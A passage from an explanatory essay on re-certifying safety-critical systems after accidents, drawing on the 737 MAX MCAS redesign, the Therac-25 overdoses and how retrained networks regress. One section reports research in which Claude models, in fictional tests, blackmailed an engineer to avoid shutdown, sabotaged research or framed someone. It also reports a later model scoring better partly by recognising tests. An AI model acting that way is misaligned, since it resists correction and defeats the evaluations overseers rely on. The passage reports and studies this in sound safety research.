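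Fresh cases are hardest to find after an accident, when the maker needs them most. It may have only a few dozen recordings of dangerous lows after exercise, and each can be used for training or testing, but not both. Using most of them for training gives the network its best chance of improving, but leaves too few to show that it has. The maker could collect more once the new version is in use, but customers would then be wearing the pump before the maker knew whether the network had improved.

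## Fourth view: certify the changed system again

Under a change plan, the maker of the insulin pump decides whether its repair fits the plan and has passed the tests. On the fourth view, someone outside the company should decide this before the pump goes back into use.

A regulator approves a particular design of aircraft or pump, based largely on tests of that design. The approval doesn't cover a changed design. The old test results still apply to the parts the change didn't affect, but somebody has to work out which parts those are. After an accident, the maker is badly placed to do this because its judgement is already in doubt and it is under pressure to get the system back into service.

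Hardly anyone who holds this view wants makers to repeat the full certification after every fix. Aviation rules have required approval of design changes for decades, and they require more new evidence for larger changes.

### How aviation grades a change

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an airliner's design once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the airworthiness rules. When the manufacturer changes the design, it first classifies the change as minor or major. Under the federal rules in eCFR, a minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. The manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, before sending the agency any data. All other changes are major. For these, the manufacturer must submit its data, explain how it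 showed that the change and the affected areas comply with the rules, and certify that it has met the requirements.

The next step is to decide which version of the airworthiness rules applies, since the FAA keeps tightening them and many aircraft are based on old designs. Under the "changed product rule," the manufacturer must normally meet the rules in force when it applies for the change. It may use older ones if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the change doesn't affect the part in question, or the newer rule would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Like the FDA, the FAA takes earlier changes into account.

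Manufacturers rarely have to restart certification from the beginning. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that almost the whole investigation of compliance must be repeated.

In 2012 the FAA narrowed the changed product rule. The earlier text required the manufacturer to show that the "changed product" complied, which could mean the entire aircraft. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* limited the requirement to the change and the areas it affects, which the agency said was its original intent.

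### One small software change

The main standard for software is DO-178C, which requires more evidence when a failure could have worse consequences. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) explains how to modify software that the agency approved under earlier editions, and the central step is a change impact analysis. Europe has closely matching guidance.

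In an invented example, an airliner's automatic brakes read each wheel's speed 50 times a second. If a sensor reads zero five times in a row (0.1 seconds), the software treats it as failed and switches the automatic brakes off. On a bumpy runway, a loose connector makes a sensor read zero eight times in a row, the brakes switch off, and the aircraft stops uncomfortably close to the end. The manufacturer wants to raise the limit from five readings to fifteen.

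Before editing anything, the engineers review the software's service history and open problem reports. The FAA also expects them to correct any related weakness in how they develop software. Here they find that whoever chose the 0.1-second limit had looked only at data from smooth runways. If the engineers corrected the number but not how they choose data, the next limit could be wrong for the same reason.

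The change probably counts as major, because it affects how the brakes operate. It is unlikely to count as significant, so the older airworthiness rules still apply. The engineers then list what the change could affect. FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) suggests covering requirements, code, tools, hardware, interfaces and configuration data, including items that nobody edited but that the change affects. The result might look like this:

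| Item | Effect of the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for declaring a sensor failed | New limit | Review the requirement again |
| Code that counts missed readings | One number differs | Review it and rerun its tests |
| Anti-skid function | Same code, but it uses the failure signal | Test again with gaps of different lengths |
| Brake temperature display | Same computer, no shared data | Keep, after checking timing and memory |
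| Compiler and test tools | None | Keep |
| Processor and wiring | None | Keep the heat, vibration and interference tests |
| Stopping distance | None while the sensors work | Keep, but add landings with a sensor gap |

The anti-skid row shows why the analysis is needed. That function takes a zero reading to mean a locked wheel and releases the wheel's brake until the software declares the sensor failed. With the new limit, it could release a good brake for 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft would travel another 14 metres with that brake off. The engineers may decide this is acceptable, but they would not have tested it if they had looked only at the line they edited.

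Aviation also has a limited form of the third view. The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), which the agency replaced in 2018, let airlines modify certain software within agreed limits without going back to the FAA. It allowed this only if the changes could not reduce safety margins, add to the crew's workload or interfere with the rest of the software. Important repairs after an accident would rarely qualify.

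### How the 737 MAX passed

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented test of this view. The function that went wrong was ordinary code that engineers could read, so the case shows that re-certification can fail even without a neural network.

The FAA certified the MAX in 2017 as a new version of the 737, a design that dates from 1967. The MAX's engines are bigger than those on earlier 737s and sit higher and further forward. In some steep manoeuvres, they made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to address this. When the nose pointed too far above the direction of flight, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

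Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further, by up to 2.5 degrees. After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some of its safety documents to describe the extension. MCAS was already a design change, and Boeing changed it again without fully reassessing it.

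MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. Pilots could bring it back up with a switch on the control wheel, but five seconds after they let go, MCAS would push it down again. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have moved just over one degree by then, which pilots should have been able to overcome. FAA guidance suggested such reaction times, but the joint review found no studies behind it. A crew that took nine seconds to respond would have faced the full 2.5 degrees of movement, followed by another push.

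Three weaknesses in the certification let this through.

The first was the boundary of the investigation. Boeing had carried the angle-of-attack sensors over from the previous 737, and the new design didn't change how they worked, so they were neither part of the change nor an area affected by it. But MCAS depended on them. The joint review recommended that regulators also look at areas *affecting* a change.

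Nobody had analysed MCAS as a whole, either. Boeing reused parts of the old aircraft's safety analysis and spread the description of MCAS over several documents, which made it hard for FAA staff to see what MCAS could do.

Independent review was also largely missing. The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated it to a Boeing unit that did certification work on the agency's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

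Supporters of the fourth view can fairly say that the delegation was a failure to apply it, but they can't say the same of the boundary problem. The joint review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and the rule still let them leave the sensors out of the assessment.

### The first fix, and the second crash

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, when the crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely at their destination. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures. On 7 November it ordered a revised procedure for pilots as an interim measure and told Boeing to work on the software.

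In effect, the FAA relied on one case in which another crew had met the failure and survived. The next crew might be slower or face more distracting alarms. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

### The redesign and what the review found

Boeing began with a narrow repair that changed when MCAS could activate and reset. The review then widened to the whole system that moves the stabiliser automatically. The FAA (2020) describes the main changes to MCAS:

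- It compares two sensors and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time.
- It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack rises too high.
- It stops before it has moved the stabiliser so far that pilots can't control the aircraft with the column alone.

Any of these would have helped in the accident flights. But the wider review also found problems that replaying the accidents would not have revealed. Boeing and the FAA identified a very unlikely flight control computer fault that could move the stabiliser without MCAS, and that pilots would have had to counter quickly. Boeing added software that makes the two computers check each other's commands and block wrong ones.

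The FAA also rechecked the entire stabiliser control system and found that some of its wires ran too close together to meet a 2007 safety rule. A single short circuit could have affected more than one of them. Boeing rerouted wires in 12 places. The fault was unrelated to the software repair and had been in the aircraft since its first certification.

The repair caused a new problem. During test flights of the new software, a warning light for the stabiliser came on because the two computers were using slightly different input data, so Boeing revised the software again. Without those flights, pilots might have had false warnings about the system that had caused two crashes.

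### What the FAA required before the MAX flew again

This time the FAA delegated none of the compliance decisions on the MCAS change. It required a single safety analysis covering MCAS and everything connected to it. More than 40 of its staff worked on the review full time, and the agency counted over 60,000 hours of work. Regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union assessed the changes and the proposed training. A separate board of experts who had not worked on the first certification also reviewed Boeing's proposals.

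Even so, Boeing did most of the testing. The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of company flight and simulator tests and carried out about 50 hours of its own. Certifying a system again seldom means that someone else has repeated the company's tests. Fifty hours may still be enough, because an assessor can choose the tests that matter most and check the company's data for the rest.

Some of the evidence was also thin. To check how pilots would cope, Boeing put four airline crews in a simulator, and each flew at least four of seven failure scenarios. If one crew in ten would make a particular dangerous mistake, there is a 66% chance that none of the four would make it. The FAA had other support for its conclusions, including a design that no longer relied on quick reactions, which is a sounder basis than the behaviour of four crews.

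The FAA lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020. Airlines still had to install the new software, separate the wires, test both angle-of-attack sensors on every aircraft and retrain their pilots. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) adds that FAA staff would inspect each newly built MAX in person. Even after one of the most demanding re-certifications on record, Boeing planned a 24-hour room to monitor every MAX flight, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020).

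Surprisingly, the FAA classified the redesign as neither "substantial" nor "significant", partly because it did not change the assumptions used for certification. Yet the accidents had shown that one of those assumptions, about how fast pilots would react, was badly wrong. The classification depends on how much a change alters the aircraft, not on how much the accident revealed about the earlier approval. After an incident, even a one-line repair may correct an error that runs through the whole safety analysis. The MAX got 60,000 hours of attention because two aircraft had crashed, but the rules would have allowed much less.

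The joint review recommended that regulators assume a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise, and that they count the flight crew and maintenance staff as part of the system. Industry practice has moved some way in this direction. The latest edition of a standard guide to developing aircraft systems requires a documented change impact analysis and adds a method for studying cascading effects, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*. Jama sells software for managing such documents, so it has a commercial interest in the requirement.

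A broad investigation still has limits. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts needed to hold the panel in place. The 2020 review covered the aircraft's design, so it supported strong claims about MCAS and the stabiliser but could not establish that Boeing would build every later aircraft correctly.

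### Newer rules for changed AI systems

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to "high-risk" AI systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

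A repair after an accident will usually be unforeseen, so the argument will be about whether it affects compliance. The definition doesn't settle whether a change that only improves compliance counts. The FDA's guidance is clearer, since it treats a large improvement as a reason for review. The Act also has its own version of a change plan. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications.

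A new conformity assessment isn't always independent, because the Act lets makers of many high-risk systems assess their own systems. As passed in 2024, the Act also leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own sectors' laws, so it would cover the insulin pump but not the shuttle. The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. There is still very little practice to show how assessors will interpret "substantial".

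United Nations Regulation 156 covers software updates to road vehicles in countries that use the UN's type-approval system, which do not include the United States. An authority first audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates. The manufacturer must then assess whether each update affects an approved system or adds a function that the vehicle did not have at approval. The manufacturer must go back to the authority if an update affects the approval, but can release other updates under the audited process. The manufacturer therefore makes the first and most important judgement, as Boeing did when it decided how to describe MCAS.

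The UN has also been developing a broader regulation on automated driving. Its expert group on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the group's parent forum for a vote in June. The draft calls for a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests, and monitoring once vehicles are in use, so it combines several of the four views.

Aviation regulators are adapting their methods to machine learning more cautiously. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed learning assurance, which adds requirements for the training data, the training process and the trained model to the usual ones for software. European and American standards bodies have been writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, along similar lines. It concentrates on models that engineers train before release and then freeze. Under that approach, a retrained model counts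 as a new model, and the maker has to show again that it meets its requirements.

### Does the process work for a learned component?

Critics doubt that re-certifying a neural network reveals much about it. In conventional certification, engineers can trace a requirement, such as waiting for fifteen missed readings, to a line of code and then to a test. When the requirement changes, they follow these links to find what else they need to check. But no line of code or identifiable group of parameters carries out the requirement that the shuttle detect people from 25 metres away, so engineers can trace it only as far as the network as a whole.

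Retraining can alter a network's behaviour anywhere, so a change impact analysis has little basis for treating any behaviour as unaffected. An engineer who lists only "pedestrians at dusk" as affected is guessing. The maker can still review its documents, sign its statements and repeat its structural coverage tests, but the results would be much the same for a good network and a bad one.

The FAA's 2003 order dealt with a small version of this problem. Some software has several adjustable values that can affect safety together. Testing each value separately isn't enough, and engineers usually can't test every combination, so the FAA generally accepted only particular sets of values that someone had verified together. A trained network is also a set of values, perhaps millions of them, and retraining replaces it with a set that nobody has verified. By that reasoning, none of the network's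 old performance tests are valid evidence after retraining, but the evidence for the brakes, the tyres and the laser scanner is still valid.

An assessor can still do plenty of useful work outside the network. The MAX's sensor problem, computer fault and wiring problem all involved what one part of the aircraft relied on another to do, and finding those dependencies didn't require tracing requirements through a neural network. Listing dependencies could also have helped with Waymo's software release of August 2025, which changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. An engineer who listed every function that used those predictions should have found the feature that moves a car out of a bus's way. A list of everything the car relied on around school buses would also have included the remote assistants.

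An assessor has to rely on testing to judge the network itself, and the value of the testing depends on whose tests are used. If the assessor only checks that the shuttle's maker followed its own procedure, the critics are right that certifying again adds mostly paperwork. It would add knowledge if the assessor ran the new network on several thousand recorded encounters that the maker had never seen, including encounters with people in dark clothing and people pushing prams. The regulator would have to collect those recordings and, as with any reused test set, keep adding new ones.

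## Does the fix remove the cause or only one route to the failure?

The four views first disagree about the diagnosis. A maker that releases a fix after a successful replay has tested the change on one recorded scene. It expects fewer failures only because it believes it has found what caused this one. If it has found the wrong cause, or only one of several, the failures will continue.

The best-known example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine from the 1980s. It had no learned components, and its maker could read every line of the program but still repaired the wrong thing.

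### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment, because the equipment that shapes the X-rays absorbs most of the beam. A turntable moves the right equipment into place for each treatment. Its third position holds a mirror that lets the operator aim with ordinary light, and the beam should never come on in that position.

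If the strong beam fires with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient gets a huge overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software to prevent it.

On 26 July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators often did, and the same thing happened each time until the machine locked after the fifth attempt. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

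AECL couldn't make the failure happen again. It suspected that one of the three microswitches that report the turntable's position had briefly failed, so its engineers wired in the faults this theory required. They found real weaknesses. One broken connection could give the computer an ambiguous position, and the turntable's locking pin could engage when the turntable was far out of place. AECL changed the design to tolerate any single failed switch and added a software check on the turntable's movement. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of at least 100,000.

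AECL had good evidence that a failed switch could give the machine a false reading before the fix, and reason to think that it no longer could afterwards, but no good evidence for the incident claim, that a failed switch had injured the patient in Hamilton. Its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the microswitch were "inconclusive", and AECL admitted in its final report to the FDA that it could only suspect the cause. Leveson and Turner think the factor of 100,000 may have come from combining the switch's failure probability with those of other interlocks, a calculation that leaves out the software.

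AECL modified the Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, in early September 1985. In December the machine overdosed a woman there. The staff saw a striped burn on her hip and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told them the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury. Leveson and Turner quote the hospital's physicist, who later wrote that the staff had not believed in an overdose because of the new safety devices and the promised improvement. An exaggerated claim about the fix had made people less likely to recognise evidence against it.

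Two patients in Tyler, Texas, then received fatal overdoses in March and April 1986. After the first, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April, and the second overdose came four days later.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error. She had typed "x" for X-ray, then gone back and changed it to "e" for electrons, within about eight seconds. The software took those eight seconds to set magnets and stopped detecting edits partway through. The turntable therefore moved into position for electrons while the beam stayed set for X-rays. AECL still couldn't reproduce the error until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

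The overdose at Yakima in January 1987 had a different cause. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, with the mirror still in the beam. An FDA official thought the same thing had probably happened at Hamilton, but nobody can establish that now.

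By February 1987, AECL had proposed a long list of changes in response to the Tyler accidents. In an internal memo that month, an FDA division director wrote that the agency could reasonably expect these changes to correct the Tyler faults, but could not say it was reasonably confident about the safety of the entire system. After two more software faults, the FDA was no longer willing to infer the overall claim, that the system was safe, from the class claim, that the Tyler faults would be corrected.

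### Adding up the causes

When several causes can each produce a failure on their own, and two rarely act at once, their rates add:

total failure rate = rate from cause 1 + rate from cause 2 + … + rate from cause *n*

Suppose a fleet of driverless shuttles brakes too late for pedestrians ten times a month. Six cases come from low detection scores for people in dark clothing, three from dirt on the camera, and one from a wrong prediction of which way a person will walk. The maker retrains the network and completely fixes the first problem. This removes 60% of the failures, but four a month remain. If they occur independently, the chance of a month without any late braking is only about 2%.

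A late stop the following week would show that the maker was wrong to call the problem solved, but not that the retraining had failed.

The sum also limits how much any single repair can achieve:

largest possible improvement = 1 ÷ (1 − share of failures due to that cause)

Removing the cause of 60% of failures can reduce the failure rate by a factor of at most 2.5. To reduce it by a factor of 100,000, the cause removed must account for at least 99.999% of all failures. AECL could justify its claim of a 100,000-fold improvement only if it knew that almost nothing except a microswitch could cause an overdose, but it had barely considered the software.

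Waymo's hotfix addressed one cause of the school-bus incidents, but the remote assistant's wrong answer in January was a different cause. If NHTSA's recall query establishes what caused the later incidents, it may show how many of all the incidents the hotfix could have prevented.

The causes may also affect one another. If a repaired shuttle stops for more people and then asks a remote operator whether to continue, it will receive more wrong answers even if the operators are as accurate as before. Subtracting the repaired cause's old failure rate from the total would then overstate the benefit of the fix.

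A maker can sometimes prevent a failure without finding every cause, by blocking a step that all the causes share. Every Therac-25 overdose required the beam to keep firing. Its maker, AECL, eventually added a hardware circuit that shut the beam off after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the cause, and a separate gauge of the turntable's position. A consultant had recommended such a gauge in September 1985, after the Hamilton overdose. Canada's radiation regulator had also wanted dose-rate errors to end the treatment, but AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could resume treatment after an error from five to three.

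The older Therac-20 provides unusually good evidence for this kind of safeguard because it had the same editing fault. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a teaching machine tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, then stopped tripping for months. The physicist there traced the trips to the students' odd ways of editing. The fault injured nobody on that machine because separate circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL's quality assurance manager also said that the changes planned after Tyler, not yet installed at Yakima, would have prevented the 1987 accident there. If so, they would have stopped an overdose from a fault that AECL didn't yet know about.

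In the shuttle example, a guard that caught 95% of late stops from every cause would reduce failures from ten a month to one every two months, while perfectly repairing the largest cause would leave four a month. But the guard has to be independent of what it guards, because a backup that uses the same dirty camera would miss many of the same people. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Radiation machines also have an easy safe action, turning off the beam, which a car on a freeway lacks because stopping there can cause a crash.

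### Passing the test but keeping the tendency

AECL's first repair probably failed because its engineers had misidentified the cause. Retraining a learned system can fail in another way, by removing a behaviour in situations like those tested while leaving intact the tendency that produced it. Some of the clearest measurements of this come from language models, which researchers can test on many written scenarios.

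In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied a failure in the company's Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, a model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and compared several kinds of extra training. They measured the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

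| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row shows the obvious fix, which was to train the model on about 10,000 examples of it resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This did surprisingly little, but adding reasons helped a great deal. The researchers also ran a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour, and found that training on scenarios like the tests had not reduced it. On the original tests alone, the larger dataset appeared to have nearly eliminated the problem.

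The advice in the last row came from conversations in which the user has a dilemma and the model helps them think it through. The model never faces a temptation itself. Training on these conversations matched the best test result with about 1/28 of the text and produced the best overall audit score.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can work better than only showing it good behaviour. Reasons can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on scenarios that resembled the tests, with reasons included, did well on the tests but the improvement didn't carry over to the audit. The variety of the training examples, or how much they differ from the tests, may matter too. A good test score is more convincing when the training looked nothing like the test, since the model can't have got it by learning the test's pattern.

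Anthropic did train a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the lookalike scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in other ways.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to zero. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests, which could explain the drop even if its alignment had not improved. In their pre-release audit, Anthropic's researchers therefore steered the model's internal workings to suppress this recognition. They would have learned little from more scenarios of the same kind, because the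 model could have recognised those too.

Unlike a language model, the shuttle's perception network can't learn from a written explanation of why running people over is wrong, because it takes in images. Claude's reasoning in the blackmail scenario showed that it understood the situation and then chose badly, whereas the shuttle's network failed to register a man. The closest equivalent to teaching reasons might be to train the network to judge the distance and speed of any solid object, instead of adding trolleys to the things it brakes for. That is a guess, and the language-model results don't show that it would work. Makers of physical controllers can still borrow the method of comparing a repair aimed at the failing cases with one aimed at the suspected cause, using a final test that resembles neither set of training data.

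### Testing a diagnosis

Before testing a diagnosis, the maker should be able to reproduce the original failure, which can be much harder when the fault is intermittent. After the 1987 overdose at Yakima, AECL's tests indicated that the machine was working perfectly. If each press of "set" falls at a random point in the counter's cycle, it has a 1 in 256 chance of exposing the fault. An engineer who tries it 100 times has a 68% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 770 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

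An outsider should then choose the new variants, preferably one who doubts the diagnosis. Engineers who blame dark clothing will test many shades of it, but a sceptic would test people in pale coats who step out from behind a van. If the shuttle still brakes late for them, there is another cause. The Chicago students did this job by accident, because they didn't know how an experienced operator would use the machine and so tried things that its designers had not.

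Before running the tests, the maker should also write down what its diagnosis predicts and which results would count against that diagnosis. If dirt on the camera causes late braking, failures should become more common between cleanings and disappear when engineers clean the lens, whatever the pedestrian is wearing. AECL's diagnosis implied that overdoses would stop once a machine had the new switch design. The burn at Yakima in December 1985 contradicted this, but AECL had not committed to treating such a burn as evidence against its diagnosis, and it dismissed the burn.

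Kutasov and colleagues compared three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have encouraged it by mistake, other training might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might not have covered the kind of situation in which it occurred. The safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, with almost no cases in which the model used tools to act. In such cases, the model might fall back on patterns from its pretraining data, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

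If the third explanation is right, the model should behave worse when the scenario gives the AI a name other than Claude, and it did. Stories about well-behaved AIs should also help, even if they have nothing to do with blackmail. In one experiment, a large set of such stories, together with documents about Claude's principles, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers also found that further safety training improved behaviour, which is evidence against the first explanation. It is weaker evidence against the second, because that training used only exercises aimed at preventing harm.

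Finally, the maker can take the fix out and see whether the failure returns, because a release often contains several changes and any of them could have caused the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues ran a similar test on the steps that produced their advice data. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its written principles, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Leaving out the rewriting of users' questions raised it only to 2%, which could have been chance.

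For the shuttle, the engineers would retrain the network without the 4,000 new recordings and keep everything else the same. They would need to train several networks with the recordings and several without, because two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different networks. They should test these networks in simulation or with dummies on a closed track, to avoid putting a known fault back on the road.

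Removing the fix can show that it stops the failure in the tested scenes, but not that it addresses the underlying cause. A rule that made the shuttle brake at one particular crossing would pass this test and fail the sceptic's variants. The test would still have helped AECL in 1985. If its engineers had put the old switch design back, they would presumably have seen no overdose, just as they saw none with the new one, and would have learned that they had no way of telling whether their repair worked.

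## Can a change to a learned controller be kept from altering other behaviour?

A maker that has found the right cause of a failure can still break something else while removing it. The no-regression claim is that this did not happen, and the evidence required to support it depends on how much of the system's behaviour the fix affects. If engineers could show that a fix changes only how the shuttle treats people in dark clothing at dusk, they would need few new tests. If they can't show this, they have to treat every retrained network as a new one.

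### The record of ordinary software

Fixes to software caused problems long before learned controllers existed. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports the agency's analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998, which attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those (79%), the defect came from a change the maker made after the device first went on sale.

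Those recalls are old. Although 79% of the defects came from changes, the figures don't show what share of changes were defective, because they leave out the changes that caused no trouble. They also mix repairs with new features.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, a 2011 study by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, came closer to measuring how often fixes fail. It covered Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for bugs that depend on the timing of tasks running at once, like the Therac-25's editing fault, 39% were incorrect. Developers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. This result is also old and concerns operating systems, so a careful maker of braking software may do much better today.

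In its 2002 software guidance, the FDA warned that "a seemingly small local change may have a significant global system impact" and told manufacturers to follow every change with an impact analysis and regression tests. This advice still stands, because the FDA has since replaced only the section on production and quality-system software. But a change to a neural network leaves no changed lines of code for the analysis to trace.

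### How a correction spreads

Write the controller as *u* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the sensor input, *θ* is the list of parameters and *u* is the action. If retraining changes the parameters by a small amount Δ, then

change in the action at *x* ≈ *J*(*x*)Δ

Here *J*(*x*) is the derivative of the action with respect to the parameters. It has one number per parameter, which is how much the action at *x* rises when that parameter rises by one unit. Multiplying each number by the change in its parameter and adding the results gives the effect on the action. If two inputs have large numbers for the same parameters, correcting the action at one will usually change the action at the other, even if the two scenes look nothing alike to a person.

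A tiny invented braking network shows this happening. It has two inputs: a score *s* for how upright the shape ahead is, and a score *m* for how fast it moves sideways. Two units process them:

unit 1 = max(0, *s* − 1)

unit 2 = max(0, *m* − 1)

braking = 1 × unit 1 + 1.5 × unit 2, in metres per second squared

The man with the luggage trolley has *s* = 3 and *m* = 2, so the units give 2 and 1, and the shuttle brakes at 3.5 when it should brake at 6. Many pairs of weights would give 6. The pair closest to the old one is 2 and 2, which increases the first weight by 1 and the second by 0.5.

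An engineer could instead leave the network unchanged and add a narrow guard that brakes at 6 whenever *s* is within 0.1 of 3 and *m* is within 0.1 of 2.

| Scene | Units 1 and 2 | Right braking | Old network | Retrained | Old network with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with trolley | 2 and 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Woman with pram | 1.8 and 1.2 | 6 | 3.6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Steam from a drain | 2 and 0 | at most 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
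| Clear road | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Retraining fixes the man and also the woman with the pram, whom nobody had included. But it makes the shuttle brake too hard for steam, because steam activates unit 1 just as strongly as the man does. When engineers make the smallest weight change that corrects one input, the side effect on any other input is

side effect = correction × [*J*(other) · *J*(fixed)] ÷ [*J*(fixed) · *J*(fixed)]

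where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Only the two output weights change here, so each *J* is simply the pair of unit outputs. For steam, the side effect is 2.5 × 4 ÷ 5 = 2. For the clear road it is zero, because both units are off.

An engineer who knew about the steam could leave the first weight alone and raise the second by 2.5. The network's response to the man would then be 6, and its response to the steam would stay at 2. But its response to a van crossing well ahead, which gives 0 and 2, would rise from 3 to 8, close to an emergency stop. With only two adjustable weights, choosing the responses to the man and the steam also determines the response to the van. In a network with millions of weights, engineers can choose the responses to far more scenes, but only to scenes they have thought to include.

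The guard doesn't change how the controller responds to the steam or the clear road, but it also doesn't correct the response to the woman with the pram. Widening it to cover *s* above 2.5 and *m* above 1.5 would include her, but also a plastic sheet drifting across the road. The class claim and the no-regression claim therefore conflict for a guard too, although an engineer can read exactly which inputs a guard affects.

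The formula *J*(*x*)Δ is exact in this example but only approximate when training changes weights deeper in the network, because units then switch on and off at different inputs. In a single-input example from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, doubling one weight makes the output steeper where a certain unit is active. It also moves the point where that unit switches on from 1 to 0.5, so the unit now affects the output for inputs between 0.5 and 1 as well.

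### States the old controller never reached

Each action changes what the sensors pick up next, as *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) points out, so even a perfectly local fix can cause a new failure. Suppose the repaired shuttle stops four metres short of the man. The old shuttle hit him, so it was never stopped at dusk with him four metres ahead. The network now has to decide when to set off again, in a situation that may be missing from both its training data and its test record. If it sets off too early, the fix has exposed a flaw that the old network also had, and comparing the two networks in that situation would show no difference.

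### Counting what an update breaks

An average score can hide all of this, since an update that fixes ten cases and breaks ten others leaves it unchanged. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, gave the losses a name, negative flips, and a measure:

negative flip rate = cases right before the update and wrong after it ÷ all cases

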